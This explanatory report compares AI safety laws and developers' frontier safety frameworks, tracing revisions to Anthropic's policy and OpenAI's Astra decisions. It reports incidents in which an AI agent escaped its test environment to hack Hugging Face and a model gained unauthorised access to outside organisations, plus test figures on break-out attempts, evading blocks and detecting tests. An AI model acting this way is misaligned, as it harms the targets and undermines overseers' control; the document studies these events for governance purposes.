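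Two incidents that summer tested these powers. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

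Whether the Act covers what happened is disputed. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin describes say it therefore doesn't apply to testing. If they are right, the EU's binding rules would not yet apply when an agent does damage during a pre-release test. Under the Code, however, signatories should manage risk throughout a model's life, including before release.

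*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been, how these had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. In late November, the Commission was still gathering information. A spokesman had said in September that it could recall models "in extreme cases", so the companies had some reason to answer carefully.

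### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, mainly requires documents. It took effect in January 2026. The strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They have to do the following:

- **Publish a framework.** It explains how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it decides whether to deploy a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
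- **Publish a transparency report** by the time a new or substantially modified frontier model is deployed, with a summary of the risk assessment and of any outside evaluators' role.
- **Report critical safety incidents** to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- **Protect whistleblowers.** The developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger, and it must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

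The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a developer breaks its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but the penalty is small for a large company. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. In the EU, a fine of 3% of annual revenue would cost it about 11 days' revenue.

Under SB 53, a company could publish everything required and still release a model it judges dangerous, provided its framework allowed the release. For example, if the framework only required executives to weigh the risks against the benefits, they could find a serious risk of catastrophe, report it truthfully and launch the model anyway. If the company had instead committed in its framework to hold back any such model, the launch would violate the law.

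The law therefore gives developers a reason to promise less. OpenAI now has a *Frontier Governance Framework* for specific legal obligations, alongside its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it says includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI has not said that it separated them to limit its liability, and a company might reasonably want a simpler document for regulators. But a regulator enforcing only the first document would have fewer commitments to enforce.

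Other pressures discourage weak promises. Customers and journalists can read the framework, and a company that published a warning and then launched anyway would have supplied much of the evidence for a later lawsuit. The threat of any lawsuit deters less when the harm would be too large for the company to pay for.

### New York, Illinois and federal pre-emption

Singer and colleagues report that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 went further than California's law by banning large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed to remove the ban and bring the bill closer to SB 53.

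New York kept some terms that are stricter than California's. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, and repeated violations carry penalties of up to $3 million. The law takes effect in January 2027. Without the ban, a developer could disclose a danger and still release the model, as in California. Any state that copies California's design will have the same gap unless it adds a rule about release.

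Federal law could override all of these state laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asking for a legislative proposal to pre-empt them. The order cannot override state laws by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 was still being implemented in November 2026, when Singer and colleagues published their advice on implementation.

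### The laws compared

| Law | Mainly requires | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable? | Could a company disclose everything and lawfully release a system it judges dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | Permission | The FDA | No |
| US aircraft certification | Permission | The FAA | No |
| AI Act, Article 9 | A process | The provider, though authorities can disagree later | No, but it can choose lenient criteria |
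| AI Act, Article 55, through the Code | A process and a report to the AI Office | The developer, though the Commission can step in | Not while following the Code, but it can choose lenient criteria |
| California's SB 53 | Documents | The developer | Yes, if its framework allows it |
| New York's RAISE Act | Documents | The developer | Yes, if its framework allows it |

### Do disclosure laws produce the evidence for later rules?

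Supporters of SB 53 can accept that it would allow a dangerous release and still think it is the right place to start. Singer and colleagues see it as a first step because its disclosures should give later legislators better evidence. A state that wrote a detailed release condition today might choose a test that is useless in two years. If it first collected several years of frameworks, test results and incident reports, it could see which tests predicted trouble.

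Suppose five developers publish results from a test of whether their agents stay inside a sandbox, and all five pass. Over the next year, incident reports show that agents from two of the companies escaped. Legislators would then know not to make that test a condition of release, which they could not have learned from the test results alone.

This only works if companies look for problems and report them. A developer that has to publish its findings has a reason to run fewer or vaguer tests, and it may report late. According to 高, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Legislators also can't easily compare results if each developer chooses its own tests and describes them in its own way. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger system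 for evaluating models and enough information about serious incidents.

The EU's experience gives some support to their argument. Uuk recounts that after reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the problem, so published evidence helped a regulator ask a better question. However, several civil society groups and researchers warn in an open letter, which Uuk summarises, that the most demanding duties still rest on what developers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about test results and computing power used. If nobody can verify them, later legislators could base stricter rules on the same companies' unverified accounts.

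## Have AI developers kept to their own release conditions?

Most laws on frontier models let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, so it matters a lot whether developers follow their own rules. AI developers have far more often rewritten a rule before it applied than broken one. They have also held back several models at some disadvantage to themselves, though not always because a written rule required it.

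### What the companies promised

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first frontier safety framework (a developer's published policy for assessing severe risks and setting release conditions). The policy was built on if-then commitments and grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. A model that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons would need ASL-3, with stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about later models. It would pause if it could not get the next level's safeguards ready in time. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) presented the policy as a public promise not to build or release a potentially catastrophic model without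 safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Under the first version, OpenAI could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. The 2025 version has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, bases safeguards on what it calls critical capability levels.

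In May 2024, companies at an AI summit in Seoul signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below that point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that twelve companies had published a framework. Six others that had promised one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

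### How much the frameworks commit them to

Stelling and colleagues, from the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. They took the criteria from proposals by Campos and colleagues, which draw on aviation and nuclear power. A practice missing from the framework scored 0%, a partly addressed one 25%, and an exemplary one 100%. A commitment worded "we will" scored higher than one worded "we may consider". One researcher gave each score and two others reviewed it.

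| Company | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing and evaluating risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
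| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% | 54% |

A company that copied the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, probably because banks and nuclear operators learned long ago how to run risk committees and internal audits, and an AI company only has to adopt these practices. In risk analysis, such a company would score only 39%, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet knows how to do it well.

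No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm in deaths and dollars but did not say what probability of it would be too high. No company set a measurable requirement for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's restrictions). The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6%, because the frameworks mostly described research the companies hoped to do. Nine companies scored zero on looking for risks nobody had yet identified. OpenAI included a dedicated programme for finding such risks in its first framework but left it out of the later one.

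The results on stopping matter most for release conditions. Ten of the twelve companies explained fairly well how they decide whether to go ahead, but their promises to halt were vaguer. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50% each. OpenAI committed to "halt further development" at its Critical thresholds but did not mention withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risk were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves it wide discretion.

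The scores measure documents, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A careful company that publishes little will score lower than a careless one whose documents are well written. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, so a company gets credit for a capability threshold even if it is too high to catch anything. Scoring took judgement, and the results depend heavily on what is scored. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas here Meta came out slightly ahead. SaferAI had also helped G42, the Emirati company in third place, to write its framework.

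The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and some of the same people wrote it, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that the company is a third of the way to being safe. The 54% is harder to dismiss because it assumes only that a company could promise what another company has already promised. However, on 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the leading five had the top score, and a company with weaker models can promise more because it is less likely to have to act on its promises.

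### Lapses and edits

In October 2024, a year into its policy, Anthropic listed where it had fallen short. According to its update log (Anthropic, 2026), one round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and tests in one area were not explicitly designed to establish the policy's safety margin. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal, which seems right. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and stopped fixing the size of the margin, explaining that the short deadline had led to rushed work and that nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence.

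These explanations are reasonable, but a company that simply found its rules inconvenient would leave much the same record of missing a requirement and then loosening it.

In other cases, a developer changed a requirement before it applied. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was developing models for the level below. Under the old wording, it would have needed its ASL-4 tests by the time it had its first ASL-3 model, two months later. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, so it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

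xAI provides the clearest case of a broken promise. It had committed in its framework to share test results, and it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally publish them. Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in hacking tests. In August 2025, a month after the release, xAI published a final version without those thresholds. Where the draft had promised to notify law enforcement immediately of certain dangers, the final version had "we may notify".

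Google DeepMind's edits that year went in the same direction. One of its thresholds for AI research had been a substantial acceleration of progress, such as doubling the 2020–2024 rate, but the new version referred only to "historical rates". The company also changed its statement that it "will" update safety cases to say that it "may" update them if it thinks this necessary. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company can simplify its public text while tightening its internal practice. Neither company published reasons that would let an outsider tell whether this had happened.

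### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic published its reasons when it replaced its policy on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organisation GovAI, describes the changes. The table lists the main ones.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for the next level | Pause, unless an escape clause about competitors applies | No general commitment to pause |
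| Help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapon | ASL-3 protections | ASL-3 protections, whatever competitors do |
| Theft of the weights by a state | Stronger security at later levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that can do AI research | A written case that the risk is acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, and safety goals in place of the written case |
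| Reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models, and a public roadmap of safety goals |

In a Risk Report, Anthropic has to assess the overall risk from its models and explain why it went ahead. It must also say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If that comparison with other companies played a major part in the decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, must approve the report. The roadmap contains goals that Anthropic will publicly grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

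#### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while the others carried on, it says, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

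The argument holds only if competitors are likely to continue and the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. The first condition is plausible, but every developer finds it easy to believe the second about itself.

Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply, and its announcement of version 3.0 gives biology as an example (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing the tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because better models had appeared by the time it finished. A single company may also be unable to put some of the later safeguards in place. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a US research institute, which found that RAND's highest security level is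 "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Williams and Freund report that another of Anthropic's reasons was the problem of ambiguous thresholds with disruptive consequences. Suppose the evidence leaves staff evenly divided on whether a model has crossed a threshold. They can say "probably" if they would only have to write a report, but they have a strong reason to say "not yet" if they would have to stop work for a year. The public then gets a misleading picture of the risk.

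A similar case arose that month. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold. A defender can fairly say that Anthropic had been open about a test that no longer worked, and a critic can fairly say that it changed the rule just as its models reached the threshold.

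#### Critics and defenders

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the new version broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The 2023 policy contained an escape clause, so the promise was never absolute. But the clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic let people think the commitment was binding.

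Williams and Freund also think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with an unacceptable risk. Under the old policy, releasing a model without adequate safeguards would have been a public scandal. Because a pause would have been costly, it would also have been a believable sign of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic concludes that the risk is too high and then justifies the release will not have the same effect. Williams and Freund worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will copy the weaker commitments but not the extra reporting. And since Anthropic blames its decision on a lack of collective action, they think it should be pushing harder for regulation.

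Even so, they ended up more favourable than they started. In their view, a company that could not meet its old commitments alone could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and it now reports on risky models that only its own staff can use, which no other company did systematically. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

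Williams and Freund's three options leave out less demanding promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its competitors did. They themselves suggest some, such as a minimum level of safety staffing, or board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability. It is also hard to know whether Anthropic would have broken the old promise, because it never had to choose whether to keep it. In July 2026 Anthropic said the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and others don't, "has not yet arisen".

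#### Later versions

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company can pause whenever it sees fit. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, which is a real gain in independence. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.4, in July, requires Anthropic to disclose publicly where it has made redactions. It also reduced the number of people guaranteed to see the full text, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. The threshold for automated AI research changed again. Anthropic now counts it as crossed if models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress roughly doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. The second test is not met if AI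 speeds up research but other factors slow it by the same amount. That is defensible if the worry is runaway acceleration, but it makes the threshold harder to reach.

### Clauses about competitors

Anthropic broadened its escape clause before removing it. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. From 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if it lowered them.

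Version 3 reversed the arrangement, so Anthropic now starts from a lower level of safeguards and raises it in certain circumstances. It will delay a model that crosses the threshold for automated research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if all its relevant competitors can show strong safeguards that it can't yet match. If one competitor finds a better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay any model.

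Anthropic's two commitments to delay leave many situations uncovered. For example, if three companies are within months of each other and one has poor safeguards, neither commitment applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all careful. A delay would also hurt Anthropic most in this situation. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

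OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. The public announcement is the most useful of these conditions because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI was using the clause. OpenAI still decides whether each condition has been met.

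Google DeepMind and Meta also measure some risks against what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, defends such comparisons, arguing that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful developer whose competitors ignore them. Stelling and colleagues warn that if every company measures itself against the others, one company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for all of them.

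### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had not established that the model could seriously help someone make a weapon, but it could not rule this out. Since 2024, Anthropic's policy had required it to show that a model was far enough below a threshold. Uncertainty was therefore enough to trigger the safeguards, though it would not have been under a policy that required proof of danger.

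The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic introduced the safeguards because of a written rule. It says the rule led it to develop better classifiers than it otherwise would have, at a reasonable cost. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, emphasised how much effort the safeguards took.

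Anthropic had also edited the rule about a week before the launch. Its standard for protecting the model from theft already excluded highly sophisticated employees working for a state. On 14 May, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider a state had compromised. It argued that the biological threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the restrictions, and that few employees were capable of stealing the model. This argument may well be correct, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it six months earlier, when no launch was pending.

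### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners doing defensive security work, although no capability threshold in its policy required this. Earlier versions of the policy had listed hacking as something Anthropic was assessing, without setting a threshold, and version 3.0 had removed that reference two months earlier. Executives therefore relied on their own judgement, and their decision was arguably stricter than the one the written policy would have produced.

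Anthropic gave up whatever it would have earned by selling its best model to everyone, and defenders outside the chosen group had to do without it. Anthropic also remains free to decide differently next time. A hospital planning its security could not have told from the policy whether or when a model with these abilities would go on general sale.

The US government, as well as companies, restricted models that year. Parekh (2026) says in the newsletter piece *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted access to OpenAI's.

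### Astra, August and September 2026

OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking. A model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. On 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking.

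OpenAI already had a second reason to slow down. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, it had stopped running frontier models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let each kind of work resume as it became safe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, and a longer hold on the largest planned run. OpenAI cited both the attack and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down. In a later account, it linked the two-week pause only to the attack, in which Astra had played no part.

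The written rule and the incident therefore both mattered, and their effects are hard to separate. The incident had shown publicly that the company's containment was inadequate, so continuing at full speed would have been awkward whatever the framework required. How closely OpenAI followed the framework is also debatable. Stelling and colleagues quote a commitment to halt development at Critical. OpenAI halted only the work that fell short of its new controls, which satisfies the commitment if those controls were good enough, and OpenAI made that judgment itself.

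#### The evidence for release

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests. Astra scored 100% on a set of tasks that involved exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of those in training, so it built a new set from 20 recent flaws in a web browser's code. While working on these, Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. With experts guiding the assessment, Astra also built an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a single file.

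OpenAI nevertheless judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It relied on several results:

- Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In tests modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time when its normal safeguards were off. Astra never did.
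- When an automatic reviewer blocked an action, Astra never tried to get round the block.
- Classifiers, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and limits on who could use its most advanced hacking abilities would provide further protection.

The refusal rate is a big improvement, but the other layers still have to stop many attacks. If an attacker makes five attempts, each with the same independent chance of success, at least one gets past Astra's refusals about 36% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The perfect scores are limited evidence because 100 tests without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to about 3% (by the rule of three), and because Astra may have detected signs that it was being tested.

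The access restrictions are probably the strongest part of the case, because they don't depend on the model behaving well. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the most advanced abilities at first. OpenAI did not cite competitors' standards when it explained the decision, so there is no sign that it used its clause about them.

#### The cost of slowing down

OpenAI reported substantial engineering work and delays to research. Monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false, so false alarms take up time too. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted OpenAI's admission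 that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work by customers.

Anthropic, the other leading developer, did not pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), its position was that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. The collective-action argument roughly predicts this, although OpenAI's pause was short and may not have set it back much.

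### Anthropic's next model, November 2026

By September, Anthropic's chief executive had changed his mind about how fast AI should advance. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

On 30 November Amodei published a second part, announcing that Anthropic had already put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had recently decided to require better security for the weights and better alignment than it then had, and that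 no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. He also announced that Anthropic would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, it would not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable.

Anthropic's executives delayed the model on their own judgement, as they had with Mythos Preview. The company had dropped its general commitment to pause nine months earlier. The delay weakens the claim that the 2026 policy showed Anthropic was determined never to stop. But without that commitment, outsiders had no right to expect the delay and would have had no grounds to complain if it hadn't happened.

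The delay was a considerable sacrifice by the industry's standards, since Amodei points out that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to safety work. Investors did not seem to mind. In another newsletter, Parekh relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading, although one morning's price is weak evidence.

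A waiting period after each new model would probably slow AI progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Research would continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one.

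The AI Futures Project has serious disagreements with Amodei's essay. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls it a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, and probably an international agreement. The mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. He had earlier compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

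These criticisms judge the delay by its effect on the whole industry, but Anthropic aimed only to have better protection before it trained this model. A hundred people working for six weeks do about eleven and a half person-years of work, which could make the weights significantly harder to steal. If it doesn't, Amodei's "at least" allows for a longer delay. Anthropic will decide in January whether it has met its new standard.

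## Why can the documents be complete and the system still be unsafe?

Nearly everything outsiders know about whether AI developers keep their promises comes from documents the developers wrote. A company can finish all of these documents on time, describe its procedures accurately, and still run a dangerous system. Older industries have often discovered this after an accident. Researchers who measured how some kinds of paperwork affect safety have found anything from a large benefit to no detectable benefit.

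### A plan for a spill that nobody could clean up

In 2009, BP gave the US government a plan of nearly 600 pages for dealing with oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico. BP put the worst case for an exploratory well at 250,000 barrels a day and said it had access to equipment that could recover almost 500,000. The regulator approved the plan. In April 2010, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and oil ran into the Gulf for 87 days. Government scientists estimated the flow at between 50,000 and 65,000 barrels a day, about a quarter of the worst case. Over the whole spill, skimming boats collected about 3% of the oil, roughly 150,000 barrels, which was about a third of what BP had said it could recover in a day.

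BP's plan also listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none live there, and named a biologist who had died in 2005 as an expert contact. Parts of it had probably come from a plan for much colder waters.

The sociologist Lee Clarke had already called this kind of plan a "fantasy document" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). An organisation writes one when it has to show that it can control a disaster it has little experience of and no good way to stop. Clarke's examples included plans for evacuating part of Long Island after a nuclear accident and for cleaning up a huge oil spill in Alaska. The planners, who Clarke thought could be sincere, make the disaster look manageable by treating it as a larger version of something familiar. For example, crews know how to clean up a small spill in a harbour, so a big one in open water seems to need only more boats.

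The mention of walruses was embarrassing but harmless. The recovery figure did more damage, because it made it easy for the regulator not to ask whether companies should drill at that depth before anyone knew how to stop a leak there. If BP had admitted that nobody had ever capped a blowout 1,500 metres down, the regulator could have required a capping device before drilling began. Oil companies had such devices ready for the Gulf only after the spill.

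Still, the plan was useful afterwards. Members of Congress could compare BP's figure with what its boats had collected. They could also read its competitors' plans, which were nearly identical, and three of which also mentioned walruses. Nobody could have made these comparisons if BP had only assured an official over the phone that it was ready.

The ambulance service could easily write a small fantasy document. Its emergency plan might state that dispatchers will rank calls by hand if the tool fails. Two years later, half the dispatchers may have joined since the tool arrived and never ranked a call by hand. The plan would then be out of date, and the service could find this out by switching the tool off for one quiet, well-staffed evening.

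### Rules on paper and work in the operating theatre

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect to see them. A hospital without such rules would look negligent even if its patients did well. Following every rule exactly would interfere with the work, so organisations tend to let daily practice differ from the rules, and managers avoid checking too closely how much it differs.

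Surgical checklists show how much this might matter. In 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item list for surgical teams to go through aloud, which includes confirming that they have the right patient and that no sponge has been left inside. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tried it in eight hospitals around the world, comparing about 3,700 patients before the checklist with about 4,000 afterwards. Ontario later pressed all its hospitals to use a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after adoption at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* discusses both studies.

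| | First trial, before | First trial, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11% | 7% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Deaths fell by almost half in the first trial of the surgical safety checklist. In Ontario, the changes in deaths and complications were not statistically significant. Hospitals there reported using the checklist almost 100% of the time, but *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, in The Hospitalist, reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health thought this unlikely. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, a study based on watching operations, found poor compliance and described differences between surgical specialties.

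Staff ticking boxes is only one explanation for the different results. Ontario's patients were already much less likely to die, so the checklist had less to improve. Three months may be too short for surgical teams to change their habits. The first trial may also have overstated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and its result depends on roughly 56 deaths before and 32 after. The Ontario study's margin of error runs from about 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher, which rules out a halving but leaves room for a smaller improvement that would save many lives across a province. One Chilean hospital had almost 30% lower odds of death after its managers adopted the list, according to *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation and its impact*.

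Together, the studies suggest that a checklist can help a team that uses it properly, but that a government cannot get the same benefit just by requiring hospitals to report having one. Urbach and colleagues could not test this directly because they knew when each hospital adopted a checklist but not how its teams used it.

Even a checklist that staff use half-heartedly gives them something to cite. A junior nurse who thinks the surgeon is about to operate on the wrong knee can point to an item that hospital management has approved, which takes less courage than contradicting the surgeon without that support.

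### An aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot pipe low in the fuselage, where there was no fire suppression system.

The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the aircraft was lost. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that proper care in preparing the safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

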